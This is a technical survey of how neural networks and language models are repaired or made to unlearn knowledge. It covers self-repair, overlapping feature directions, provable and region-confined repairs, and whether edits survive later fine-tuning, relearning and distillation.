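*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of the network compensates for the loss of a single attention head (self-repair) in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. It compared the head's direct contribution to the output with the change in the output when that contribution was lost. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the correct token, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.8. The rest of the network has made up the other 1.2. Many heads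 in later layers showed some self-repair, though it was imperfect.

Self-repair makes deletion a misleading test of a component's importance. Two components might both be able to produce an unwanted behavior, with the second becoming active only when the first is gone. Deleting either one alone changes little, so an editor may conclude that neither matters. The six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel compensated for one another similarly.

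Compensation might also partly explain why the repair of Qwen's loops and the edits to token embeddings often worked better at strengths above 1, but those experiments don't distinguish it from other explanations.

A practical response is to measure the network again after each change. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the first round of patching changed which neurons ranked highest for a failure, and the old and new sets had an overlap of 0.83 to 0.90. Their method keeps the neurons it first selected but reruns the model and recalculates the patch up to ten times.

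### The geometry of shared directions

Superposition creates a problem that no choice of layer can avoid. Let u be the direction of a feature to keep and v the direction of a feature to remove, both of length 1. Their overlap is ρ = u·v, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. Removing v from u leaves

u − ρv, whose squared length is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

A later layer that reads along u also loses signal, because u·(u − ρv) = 1 − ρ². When the overlap ρ is 0.6, that layer receives 64% of the original signal.

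A more careful linear edit can remove v and keep u exactly, but it has to enlarge something else. To see why, split u into a part along v and a part along s, a direction of length 1 at right angles to v:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

Let P be the edit, so that Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, and therefore

Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

The edit stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that some edit achieves this bound, so it is the lowest possible worst-case stretch.

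| Overlap ρ | Signal along u after simple removal of v | Smallest worst-case stretch if u is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6. An edit that sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.75, 1) removes v and leaves u unchanged. But a third feature along (0, 1) comes out 1.25 times as long and points the same way as u, so later layers will process it as u.

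Accepting some damage to u reduces the stretch, but only slightly when the overlap is large. At an overlap of 0.95, an edit that removes v completely without stretching anything must move u by at least 0.69 of its length.

In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016, which is harmless. Directions for related concepts probably overlap much more, and those are the concepts an editor most needs to separate. This may be part of why erasing a model's knowledge of one fantasy novel damages its answers about others.

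Not all overlap comes from geometry, and concept leakage can also defeat a deletion.

### A silenced feature can return

An editor can avoid disrupting other features that share a direction by leaving that direction alone and turning off only the output for the unwanted feature. Samanta and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders that compress 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct all 16. They made two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. In separate runs where the network learned its own directions, such pairs arose 5% of the time when A and B occurred independently and 48% when they never occurred together.

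They then froze the encoder, which produces the 4 numbers, and trained the output for B to stay close to zero. The table compares this with removing B's direction. AUROC is the chance that the output for B is higher on a random input containing B than on a random input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | AUROC for B | Error in reconstructing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
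| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Silence B's output | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Removing the direction more than doubled the error for A. Silencing the output seemed to work just as well on B and did no harm to A.

But much of the information about B was still available. In a larger set of 100 such models, restoring a single number, the old bias of B's output, raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. This worked because each output is max(0, weighted sum + bias). Suppose B raises the weighted sum from 0 to 0.5. With a bias of −0.7, the output is zero whether or not B is present. With a bias of −0.1, it is 0.4 when B is present and zero when B is absent.

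The recovery was partial. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Some of the misses are unavoidable because A and B cancel. An input with 0.3 of A alone produces the same 4 numbers as one with 0.6 of A and 0.3 of B, so no output could differ between them.

In other versions of the experiment, recovery worked less well or failed.

| Network | Attempted recovery | AUROC when silenced | AUROC afterward |
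|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opposite directions | Restore bias | 0.505 | 0.815 |
| Fixed opposite directions | Drop the minus sign from negative sums | 0.505 | 0.159 |
| Extra trainable layer | Restore bias | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Directions learned in training | Restore bias | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Smooth activation function | Restore bias | 0.851 | 0.851 |

In the second row, B's output became larger but responded more strongly to A than to B, so a larger output does not prove that a feature has returned. In the last row, silencing shrank the output, but the output still differed between inputs with and without B because the smooth function never cuts small values off at zero.

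Recovery also failed when the encoder could change while B's output was being silenced. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the length of the vector by which B enters the network fell from 0.2 to 0.0023.

After the silencing, training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's vector almost as much. B carries no information about those features, so it only adds noise to their outputs, and training reduces that noise. When Samanta and colleagues set B to zero in the training inputs, its vector kept its full length. A more flexible predictor could still detect B from the shrunken vector's effect, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.93 before. Adding a little noise removed this remaining trace.

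Removing B harms A because the two share directions. But a silenced B can return even without shared directions, since restoring the bias worked about as well when A and B were at right angles (0.811). B can return because silencing it changed the output but not the internal signal.

These are toy networks, and the recovery requires a saved copy of the old bias. Still, the result suggests checking for hidden knowledge when a language model merely stops giving an answer. PISCES may have hidden some knowledge, since it did worse on multiple-choice tests than on open questions.

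### Side effects of editing facts and code

In one edit, Hase and colleagues made a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. Other facts should change with that edit, such as which national government regulates the university. Their scores measure generalization and locality but not these ripple effects. An edit that writes one new answer for one subject has no obvious way to update those other facts.

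Gu and colleagues measured how single repairs affect unrelated code. They repaired 132 programming problems one at a time, starting from the original weights each time, and tested 32 other problems after each repair. They compared their own method, ASTRA, with LoRA, AlphaEdit and STAR. AlphaEdit extends ROME and MEMIT by restricting the change to directions that stored knowledge doesn't use. STAR updates neurons chosen by attribution.

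The last three columns show the change in BLEU, a measure of how closely the model's text matches a reference answer. The success rates come from the outdated-library tasks and are averages over the six tests.

| Method | Library tasks solved | BLEU, 1B model | BLEU, 8B model | BLEU, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | – | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | −10.8% | −1.4% | −4.8% |
| STAR | 48.4% | −1.7% | +0.2% | −1.6% |
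| LoRA | 35.8% | −0.2% | +0.1% | −2.4% |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | −4.1% | −0.1% | −2.0% |

ASTRA repaired the most failures, and its side effects on the two larger models were small. The side effects were greater on the smallest model, probably because a repair there changed up to 0.95% of the neurons, compared with at most 0.52% in the larger ones.

A developer who maintains a model would make many repairs. Gu and colleagues cite earlier findings that long sequences of edits, or many edits at once, damage a model's general abilities. This may be partly because the changes to the weights add up. If 100 equally large edits change the weights in unrelated directions, together they move the weights ten times as far as one edit does. If the edits point in similar directions, they move the weights even farther.

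Published success rates can also be too optimistic. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct answer so far at every step, so early mistakes don't affect later steps. ASTRA calculates its patches this way, but it requires the right token to beat the next-highest token by five points in raw score. With a margin of one point, the right token still ranks first under teacher forcing. But the lower margin cut the success rate by 31.4 percentage points when the models had to write whole programs from a differently worded prompt. An evaluation that used only teacher forcing would probably have missed most of that loss.

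Corrections can also interfere with one another, because fixing one token changes neurons that affect other tokens in the same answer. When Gu and colleagues corrected the failing tokens one after another instead of solving for them together, success fell by 34.2 points.

Some damage appears only when the inputs change. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, edited image classifiers on tasks that included recognizing vehicles on snow, and then tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual images. Every editing method tended to make the models less robust, though methods that changed only a small part of the network did less harm. An editor can also apply part of an edit by using the weights

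(1 − α)W + αW′

where W holds the old weights and W′ the edited ones. As α rises from 0 to 1, accuracy on the edited task generally rises and accuracy on ordinary images falls, so an editor can choose a compromise.

### Sixteen repair methods compared

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, December 2025) compared 16 repair methods under the same conditions, using five image datasets and networks of 8 to 249 layers. The study kept the images used for repair separate from those used for testing, because some earlier studies had used test images to make the repairs.

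Some of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model on selected or altered data. Others solve for changes to particular layers, or locate faulty neurons and adjust only those. The table gives the averages for each kind.

| What the method changes | Errors fixed | Test images newly misclassified | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.8% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 6.0% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
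| Particular neurons | 7.3% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

New errors can outnumber repairs because a good classifier has many more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. One of the networks classified 86.2% of 5,000 test images correctly, leaving about 690 errors. At the average rates in the table, adjusting particular neurons would fix about 50 of these and create 86 new ones. Changing the whole model would fix about 102 and create 97.

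Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and in 10 of those the method changed the whole model. Repairs also worked less well on larger networks. One method fixed over 70% of the errors of an 8-layer digit classifier but 2.6% on a larger network, and on the largest it reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

Most of these methods don't give a person a description to edit, so the comparison is better evidence about changing weights than about readable forms. It supports the doubts about localization, since methods that first locate faulty neurons did worse on average than methods that retrain everything. No method was among the best at fixing errors while also preserving accuracy, robustness, fairness and the model's previous correct answers. Combining the predictions of the old and repaired models reduced the side effects, but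 this requires running both.

### Guarantees for a list of inputs

Provable repair takes a different approach. The developer states conditions that the repaired network must meet, and a solver finds weights that meet them. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Their network puts an input in class 0 if output y₀ is larger than output y₁, and otherwise in class 1. For one input that belongs in class 1, y₀ is 5.91 and y₁ is 5.62. A hidden unit with an activation of about 3.3 feeds into y₁, and the repair raises its weight by δ. This corrects the error if

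5.62 + 3.3δ ≥ 5.91, so δ must be at least about 0.09

Three other inputs belong in class 0 and must stay there:

- 6 + 4δ < 8
- 2.25 + 1.5δ < 3
- 10.5 + 7δ < 13.3

The last condition is the strictest and requires δ to be less than 0.4. Usman and colleagues raise the weight by 0.1, from 1.5 to 1.6. On real image classifiers, their method improved accuracy by up to 45.6 percentage points on data where an attacker had planted a flaw, but by only 0.2 points on ordinary errors.

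Larger repairs are harder because weights in different layers multiply one another and units can switch on or off. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur make the problem linear by keeping some weights fixed and requiring each unit to stay on or off, as it was before the edit, for every listed input. A linear program can then find a solution efficiently, but these restrictions rule out some valid repairs.

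Tao and Thakur set conditions on attributions, which show how much each word or image region affects the model's answer. An attribution is a readable form of one decision, so changing the model to meet these conditions is a kind of write-back. They listed inputs that a model had misclassified and specified what the attributions should be. For language models judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, they used the attributions of a larger model that had answered correctly.

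| Model | Listed inputs | Conditions met, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 (images) | 1,000 | 30.9% → 100% | 78.3% → 77.4% | 3 h 51 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 38.2% → 100% | 60.6% → 59.6% | 10 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 35.7% → 100% | 85.9% → 88.1% | 32 min |

Fine-tuning Qwen on the same 200 sentences met only 37.8% of the conditions and lowered its accuracy to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. Provable repair therefore works on language models with more than a billion weights, at least when the edit covers only some of their layers.

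The guarantee covers only the listed inputs and the stated conditions. A correct attribution doesn't ensure a correct answer. The measured changes in overall accuracy were small, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. In principle, a developer could add conditions requiring other inputs to keep their old answers, but no list can include every input.

### Confining a change to one region

To guarantee how a repaired network behaves on every other input, a method needs a way to switch the repair off. REASSURE, one of the 16 methods in the 2025 comparison, does this for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Such a network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one. REASSURE adds a patch network and a support network for the region that contains a failing input.

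A simple version of the idea shows how a support network can confine a patch. Suppose the region contains every input x that satisfies the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. The total amount by which an input violates them is

V(x) = sum of max(0, aᵢ·x − bᵢ)

The support network turns this into a switch:

s(x) = max(0, 1 − γV(x))

The switch is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 once the violation reaches 1/γ. If the desired correction is p(x), and its size never exceeds K, the repaired network is

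f′(x) = f(x) + max(0, p(x) − K(1 − s(x))) − max(0, −p(x) − K(1 − s(x)))

Inside the region, s is 1 and the two added terms equal p(x), so the network gets the full correction. Where s is 0, both terms are zero because p(x) lies between −K and K. This gives an exact locality guarantee:

f′(x) = f(x) whenever V(x) ≥ 1/γ

Suppose the input is a single number, the output should rise by 1 for inputs between 2 and 3, and γ is 10. The repair adds 1 at 2.5, 0.5 at 3.05 and nothing from 3.1 upward. A larger γ makes the transition narrower.

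The main drawback is that repairs may not generalize. Two similar photos often fall into different regions because they switch on different units, so a patch for one may do nothing for the other. Each repaired region also adds units to the network. In the 2025 comparison, REASSURE needed at least three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so it could run on only two of the five networks. Repairing the larger one, a 42-layer classifier of small photos, took about four minutes.

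A readable description could make the region more useful. In Liu and Yang's medical network, "women farmers over 65" is easy to express as conditions on the inputs, so a switch for that group could correct the whole group without changing any other prediction, whereas their actual repair also shifted other patients' predictions.

No comparable set of conditions on the input identifies every prompt that leads a language model to flatter its user, so an editor would have to base the switch on an internal feature instead. The guarantee would then cover inputs on which the feature is inactive, including any that lead to flattery the feature fails to detect.

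## Whether repairs survive further training

Most of the scores so far come from models tested just after repair. But developers often fine-tune a repaired model to teach it a new task, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. This training can undo a repair even when the new data is unrelated to the flaw.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of whether edits survive further training, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The researchers wrote between 100 and 10,000 new facts into language models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which uses a small auxiliary network to compute the weight change. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions and counted the facts that remained.

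### Edits lost to unrelated training

To measure the loss, Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning but not after) / (edits that worked before)

If 90 of 100 edits work at first and 60 of those still work after fine-tuning, then 30 of the 90 working edits, or 33%, have been lost. The overall success rate can understate this loss because it also counts edits that start to work only after fine-tuning. If five of the ten failed edits do so, the success rate falls to 65% instead of 60%.

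The table shows success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of questions. On zsRE, an edit counts as successful only if the model ranks the new answer first.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
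| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually removed some edits, but the number varied widely between models. Averaged over the zsRE tests, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate by 5% of its original value on GPT-J and by 74% on Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J is more stable because its MLP matrices are larger, but by their own figures they are only 14% larger than Llama 2's, which seems too little to explain the gap.

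How well edits survived also depended on the training data. GPT-J's success rate on 100 MEMIT edits was 89.9% after fine-tuning on commonsense questions with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, but only 75.6% after the same training on questions that require more factual knowledge.

In a few cases, the success rate rose after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make a model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model answered "United States" after the edit and "English" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think edits made in the same batch can interfere with one another, and that fine-tuning removed some of the interfering edits.

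The published flip ratios don't match the success rates. The highest ratio on zsRE, 25.3%, is for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, but LoRA cut the success rate there from 89.8% to 50.0%, which means at least 44% of the working edits failed. On the other dataset, CounterFact, the ratio after one run was 21%, which would leave at most 79% of edits working, but the reported success rate was higher, at 94.5%. The two measures probably count success differently, so it is safer to compare success rates.

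### Why unused directions are not safe

AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's, although AlphaEdit writes only into directions that stored knowledge doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues think the edits decayed more because of this restriction. The model's existing outputs don't depend on those directions, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits with new information without increasing its own loss.

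That explains why nothing protects the edits, but not what damages them. A step of gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of terms gkᵀ, where k is an input that the layer receives during training and g depends on the error. For any direction n at right angles to all these inputs,

(gkᵀ)n = g(k·n) = 0

so the step doesn't change how the layer responds to n. If the new data really made no use of the edited directions, plain gradient descent would leave the edits alone. Perhaps the new data do use some of these directions, or training changes earlier layers, so that the edited layer no longer receives the input the edit was made for. Common optimizers also rescale the step for each weight separately, which can spread a change into unused directions.

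Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that fine-tuning later erased had changed the activations less than edits that survived, though this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind.

### What replaces a lost edit

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares how well fine-tuned models retain edited facts and facts from their original training. Wen and Zhang mostly edited one fact at a time, and they removed fine-tuning text that shared keywords with the tested facts. The results below are for Llama-3-8B after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions.

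| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

MALMEN, like MEND, uses an auxiliary network to compute its edits. Its two columns aren't quite comparable, because the editing itself had already reduced the original facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning hardly changed them after that. The edited facts started at 100%, and even with MALMEN, fine-tuning removed 18% of them, so they seem less durable than the original facts even though both ended at similar levels.

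A model's confidence in an edit was a poor predictor of how well the edit survived further training. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for original facts, yet the original facts lasted better. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit, 29.7% after less than half a pass through the new training data, and about 5% after 1.2 passes.

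By then the model's top answer was "Intel", not the original "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern. When one model lost an edit that had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", its output was "London". A lost repair can therefore produce a new error, which a developer would miss by checking only for the old one.

### Freezing the edited layers

Wen and Zhang had edited a single early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, so they tried to protect the edit by leaving that layer out of the fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned only the layers after a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. In a second test, they fine-tuned five neighboring layers at a time. This damaged the edit most when the five were centered on the edited layer, and less when they were further away.

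Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they used AlphaEdit to edit facts from CounterFact in Llama 2. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the unedited model scores 20%.

| Layers trained after editing | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
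| Only the other layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |
| All layers, as given in this comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All layers with LoRA, as given in the main results | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| All layers with DoRA, as given in the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% |

They conclude that training only the other layers removes more edits than training all layers, which they find surprising. This result may come from a mistake in the table, because the figures of 98.0% and 90.6% are identical to those in the main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. If the main results for Llama 2 are used instead, training all layers removes at least as many edits as either option that trains only some layers.

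Even so, freezing the edited layers protected far fewer edits than in Wen and Zhang's experiment. Several differences in design could explain this. Cheng and colleagues made hundreds of edits across several layers instead of one edit in one layer. They also trained layers before the edited ones, while Wen and Zhang got their best result by training only layers well after the edited one.

The rank-one formula shows why earlier layers matter. ROME makes its edit for a particular key k\*. If training changes an earlier layer, the same subject may produce a different key k, and the edit then adds only a fraction r of the intended change:

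r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

When k equals k\*, r is 1. If r drops to 0.6, the edit supplies 60% of the intended change even though the edited weights are the same, and that may not be enough to alter the answer.

With 1,000 edits, freezing the edited layers also lowered Llama 2's score on the new tasks to 72.5%, compared with 81.0% when all layers could change. Wen and Zhang add that training fewer layers takes more passes through the data, and that many edits might leave no layers free to train.

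### Old abilities beneath a repair

A repair made by fine-tuning can leave the mechanism behind the old behavior intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using networks whose abilities they knew, including one compiled with Tracr to count the letter a. They fine-tuned that network to count b's instead. In some of the training data, the number of b's always differed from the number of a's by the same amount, so the network could keep counting a's and add a constant.

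With small training steps, the network's attention stayed on the a's. The attention pattern changed only with larger steps and data that didn't allow the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an old ability a wrapper. They found wrappers in trained transformers too. After a similar switch from counting one letter to counting another, removing 5 to 15 units could restore the original counting.

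They also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of these models then put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never been shown twists. But when both models trained on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model changed much faster.

| Training steps on stories with twists | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
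| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

These results suggest that a correction to the model's underlying computation could survive later fine-tuning, because fine-tuning tends to build on what is already there. A correction that only adds a wrapper around that computation is easier to lose. But Jain and colleagues didn't edit a compiled program and test whether the edit survived, so the claim that a correction to the underlying computation could last is only an inference.

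### Relearning removed knowledge

Researchers who erase knowledge from models often use a harder test than fine-tuning on unrelated data. They train the edited model on a little text about the erased subject and then ask it questions that the text doesn't answer. If the knowledge is gone, this training shouldn't improve the model's answers much.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on PISCES, which edits the vectors that write a concept's features. On Gemma-2-2B, the score for the erased concept rose from 14.3% to 51.5% with PISCES, and back up to 85.4% with the method that had come closest to PISCES in removing the concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score with PISCES rose from 7.7% to 65.4%, recovering more than half of what the edit had removed.

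Ashuach and colleagues left open how well CRISP would resist attempts to recover the removed knowledge. Suslik and colleagues later tested this on their 18 concepts. The table gives the results for Llama, whose original accuracy was 84.4%. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | After removal | After relearning | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 82% |
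| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 44% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 77% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 40% |
| Direction removal + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 11% |

CRISP uses readable features to choose what to suppress and RMU doesn't, but both lost most of their effect, so using features to choose the target doesn't make a removal last. How the edit gets into the weights may matter more. CRISP and RMU both train the model, while PISCES and direction removal change the weights by formula, and Suslik and colleagues suggest that formula-based methods resist relearning better. Jain and colleagues' wrappers would help explain this, though the PISCES result on Llama shows that a removal made by formula doesn't always last.

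EMBER, the edit to token embeddings, made the clearest improvement, roughly halving the share that CRISP and RMU regained. It helped less on Gemma, where it lowered accuracy after relearning from 55% to 42% for CRISP and from 56% to 47% for RMU. Training can probably rebuild a concept from knowledge left in the embeddings, so a removal that misses one of the places where a model stores the concept may not last even if it passes the first test.

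### Editing the place where a model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked whether the choice of layers affects how long an edit lasts. They edited three language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two stages. Some MLP layers first look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

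To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the correct sport from the activations and looked for the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the whole model and components chosen by causal tracing, which measures effects on the final answer.

In the relearning test, each model was retrained on the true sports of half the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. Models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other edits did.

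Probes suggest why. In models edited by causal tracing, probes could still recover the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers, so the edit had mainly changed how the model turned that information into an answer. Many locations may work for the edit itself, as Hase and colleagues found, but some leave the old information where later training can use it.

The relearning evidence is narrow, however, because Guo and colleagues could use this test on only one of their tasks. In another, they changed the sport of every basketball player, so a model retrained on half the players could infer the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, relearning recovered almost nothing whichever components they had edited.

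### Distilling an edited model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that good behavior after a repair doesn't guarantee the repair will last. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, including on Korean text. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

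They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, so testing those outputs would not have revealed the difference in durability.

This suggested a practical method, which is to remove the unwanted ability in the usual way and then distill the edited model into a new network. The new network copies the model's behavior without copying the traces of the ability left in its weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with three removal methods, and for all three the new networks relearned the ability more slowly than the edited models did. In some cases, they relearned it almost as slowly as a network trained from the start without the unwanted data.

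Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the edited one only partly before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random value. The network then learns to imitate the version of itself from before this change. A larger α makes the removal last longer but requires more training. An α of 0.2 helped when removing Korean, while removing multiplication and division from another model took at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation.

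The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B. With an α of 0.25, dangerous knowledge was harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.9% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on.

Distillation replaces the old weights, while a patch keeps whatever in them makes the old behavior easy to relearn. Barnes's plan to rebuild a whole network would also end with distillation, so it might have the same advantage. But distillation copies any flaw that still shows in the edited model's outputs, and it may lose good behavior that rarely appears in the distillation data.

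### Edited rules, programs and concepts

Nearly all of these data concern new facts or removed knowledge. Tests of edits made through a readable form are much rarer. For sparse features, the main ones are the relearning results for PISCES and CRISP. For programs, the closest is Jain and colleagues' work on compiled networks. Comparable measurements for hand-edited rules or pruned concepts are hard to find, so their durability mostly has to be inferred.

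Pruned concepts are the easiest case to reason about. In a linear label predictor with the usual loss, one training example changes a concept's weight by

change in w = η × (y − p) × c

where η is the size of the training step, y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not, p is the probability the model gives the label, and c is the concept score. Suppose an editor has set the weight of "dog" for the label "table" to zero, and later training includes a photo of a table with a dog. If η is 0.1, p is 0.7 and c is 1, the weight rises to 0.03. It will keep growing if the new photos of tables usually include dogs. If dogs are no more common with tables than with other objects, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel.

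The survival of such an edit therefore depends on whether the new data contain the old misleading pattern. Both Cheng and colleagues and Wen and Zhang used unrelated data, so their results are little evidence about this risk. An editor can remove this risk by deleting the connection or freezing its weight at zero, much as SHIFT kept unwanted features at zero during retraining, though the model might still learn to rely on a related concept instead.

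### Protecting a repair during later training

The simplest remedy is to apply the repair again after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues mention this only as a drawback of fragile edits and didn't test how well a second edit works. Reapplying a rank-one patch takes little compute, but adding the old change again may not be enough, because fine-tuning also shifts the activations that the patch responds to. Measuring the keys or directions again and recomputing the patch would be safer.

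A developer who controls the whole process could also fine-tune first and repair last. This avoids losing the edits during fine-tuning and may also improve performance on the new task. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, editing a model before fine-tuning lowered its scores on the new tasks by an average of 6% with LoRA and 15% with full fine-tuning. Repairing last doesn't help when other people fine-tune the released model.

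Cheng and colleagues propose two ways to protect edits during fine-tuning, but they tested neither. One penalizes changes to the activations in the edited layers. BLOCK-EM's penalty on selected features is a related idea, and its protection weakened as training went on. The other removes the part of each update that would interfere with the edit. For a single edited key k, one could replace an update ΔW with

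ΔW′ = ΔW(I − kkᵀ/‖k‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. Then ΔW′k = 0, so the layer's output for k stays exactly the same. As with freezing, this works only as long as earlier layers keep producing k for the same input. Each protected key also removes one direction in which the layer can learn, so thousands of edits could leave little room for new tasks.

Another option is to keep examples of the repair in the later training data. This requires no access to the edited layers and would work even if nobody knew where in the weights the repair was. Neither of the two studies of edited facts tried it, but one of Wen and Zhang's results gives it some indirect support. ROME's edits survived best when the later training used other facts written in the same format as the edits, and much less well when it used ordinary web text.
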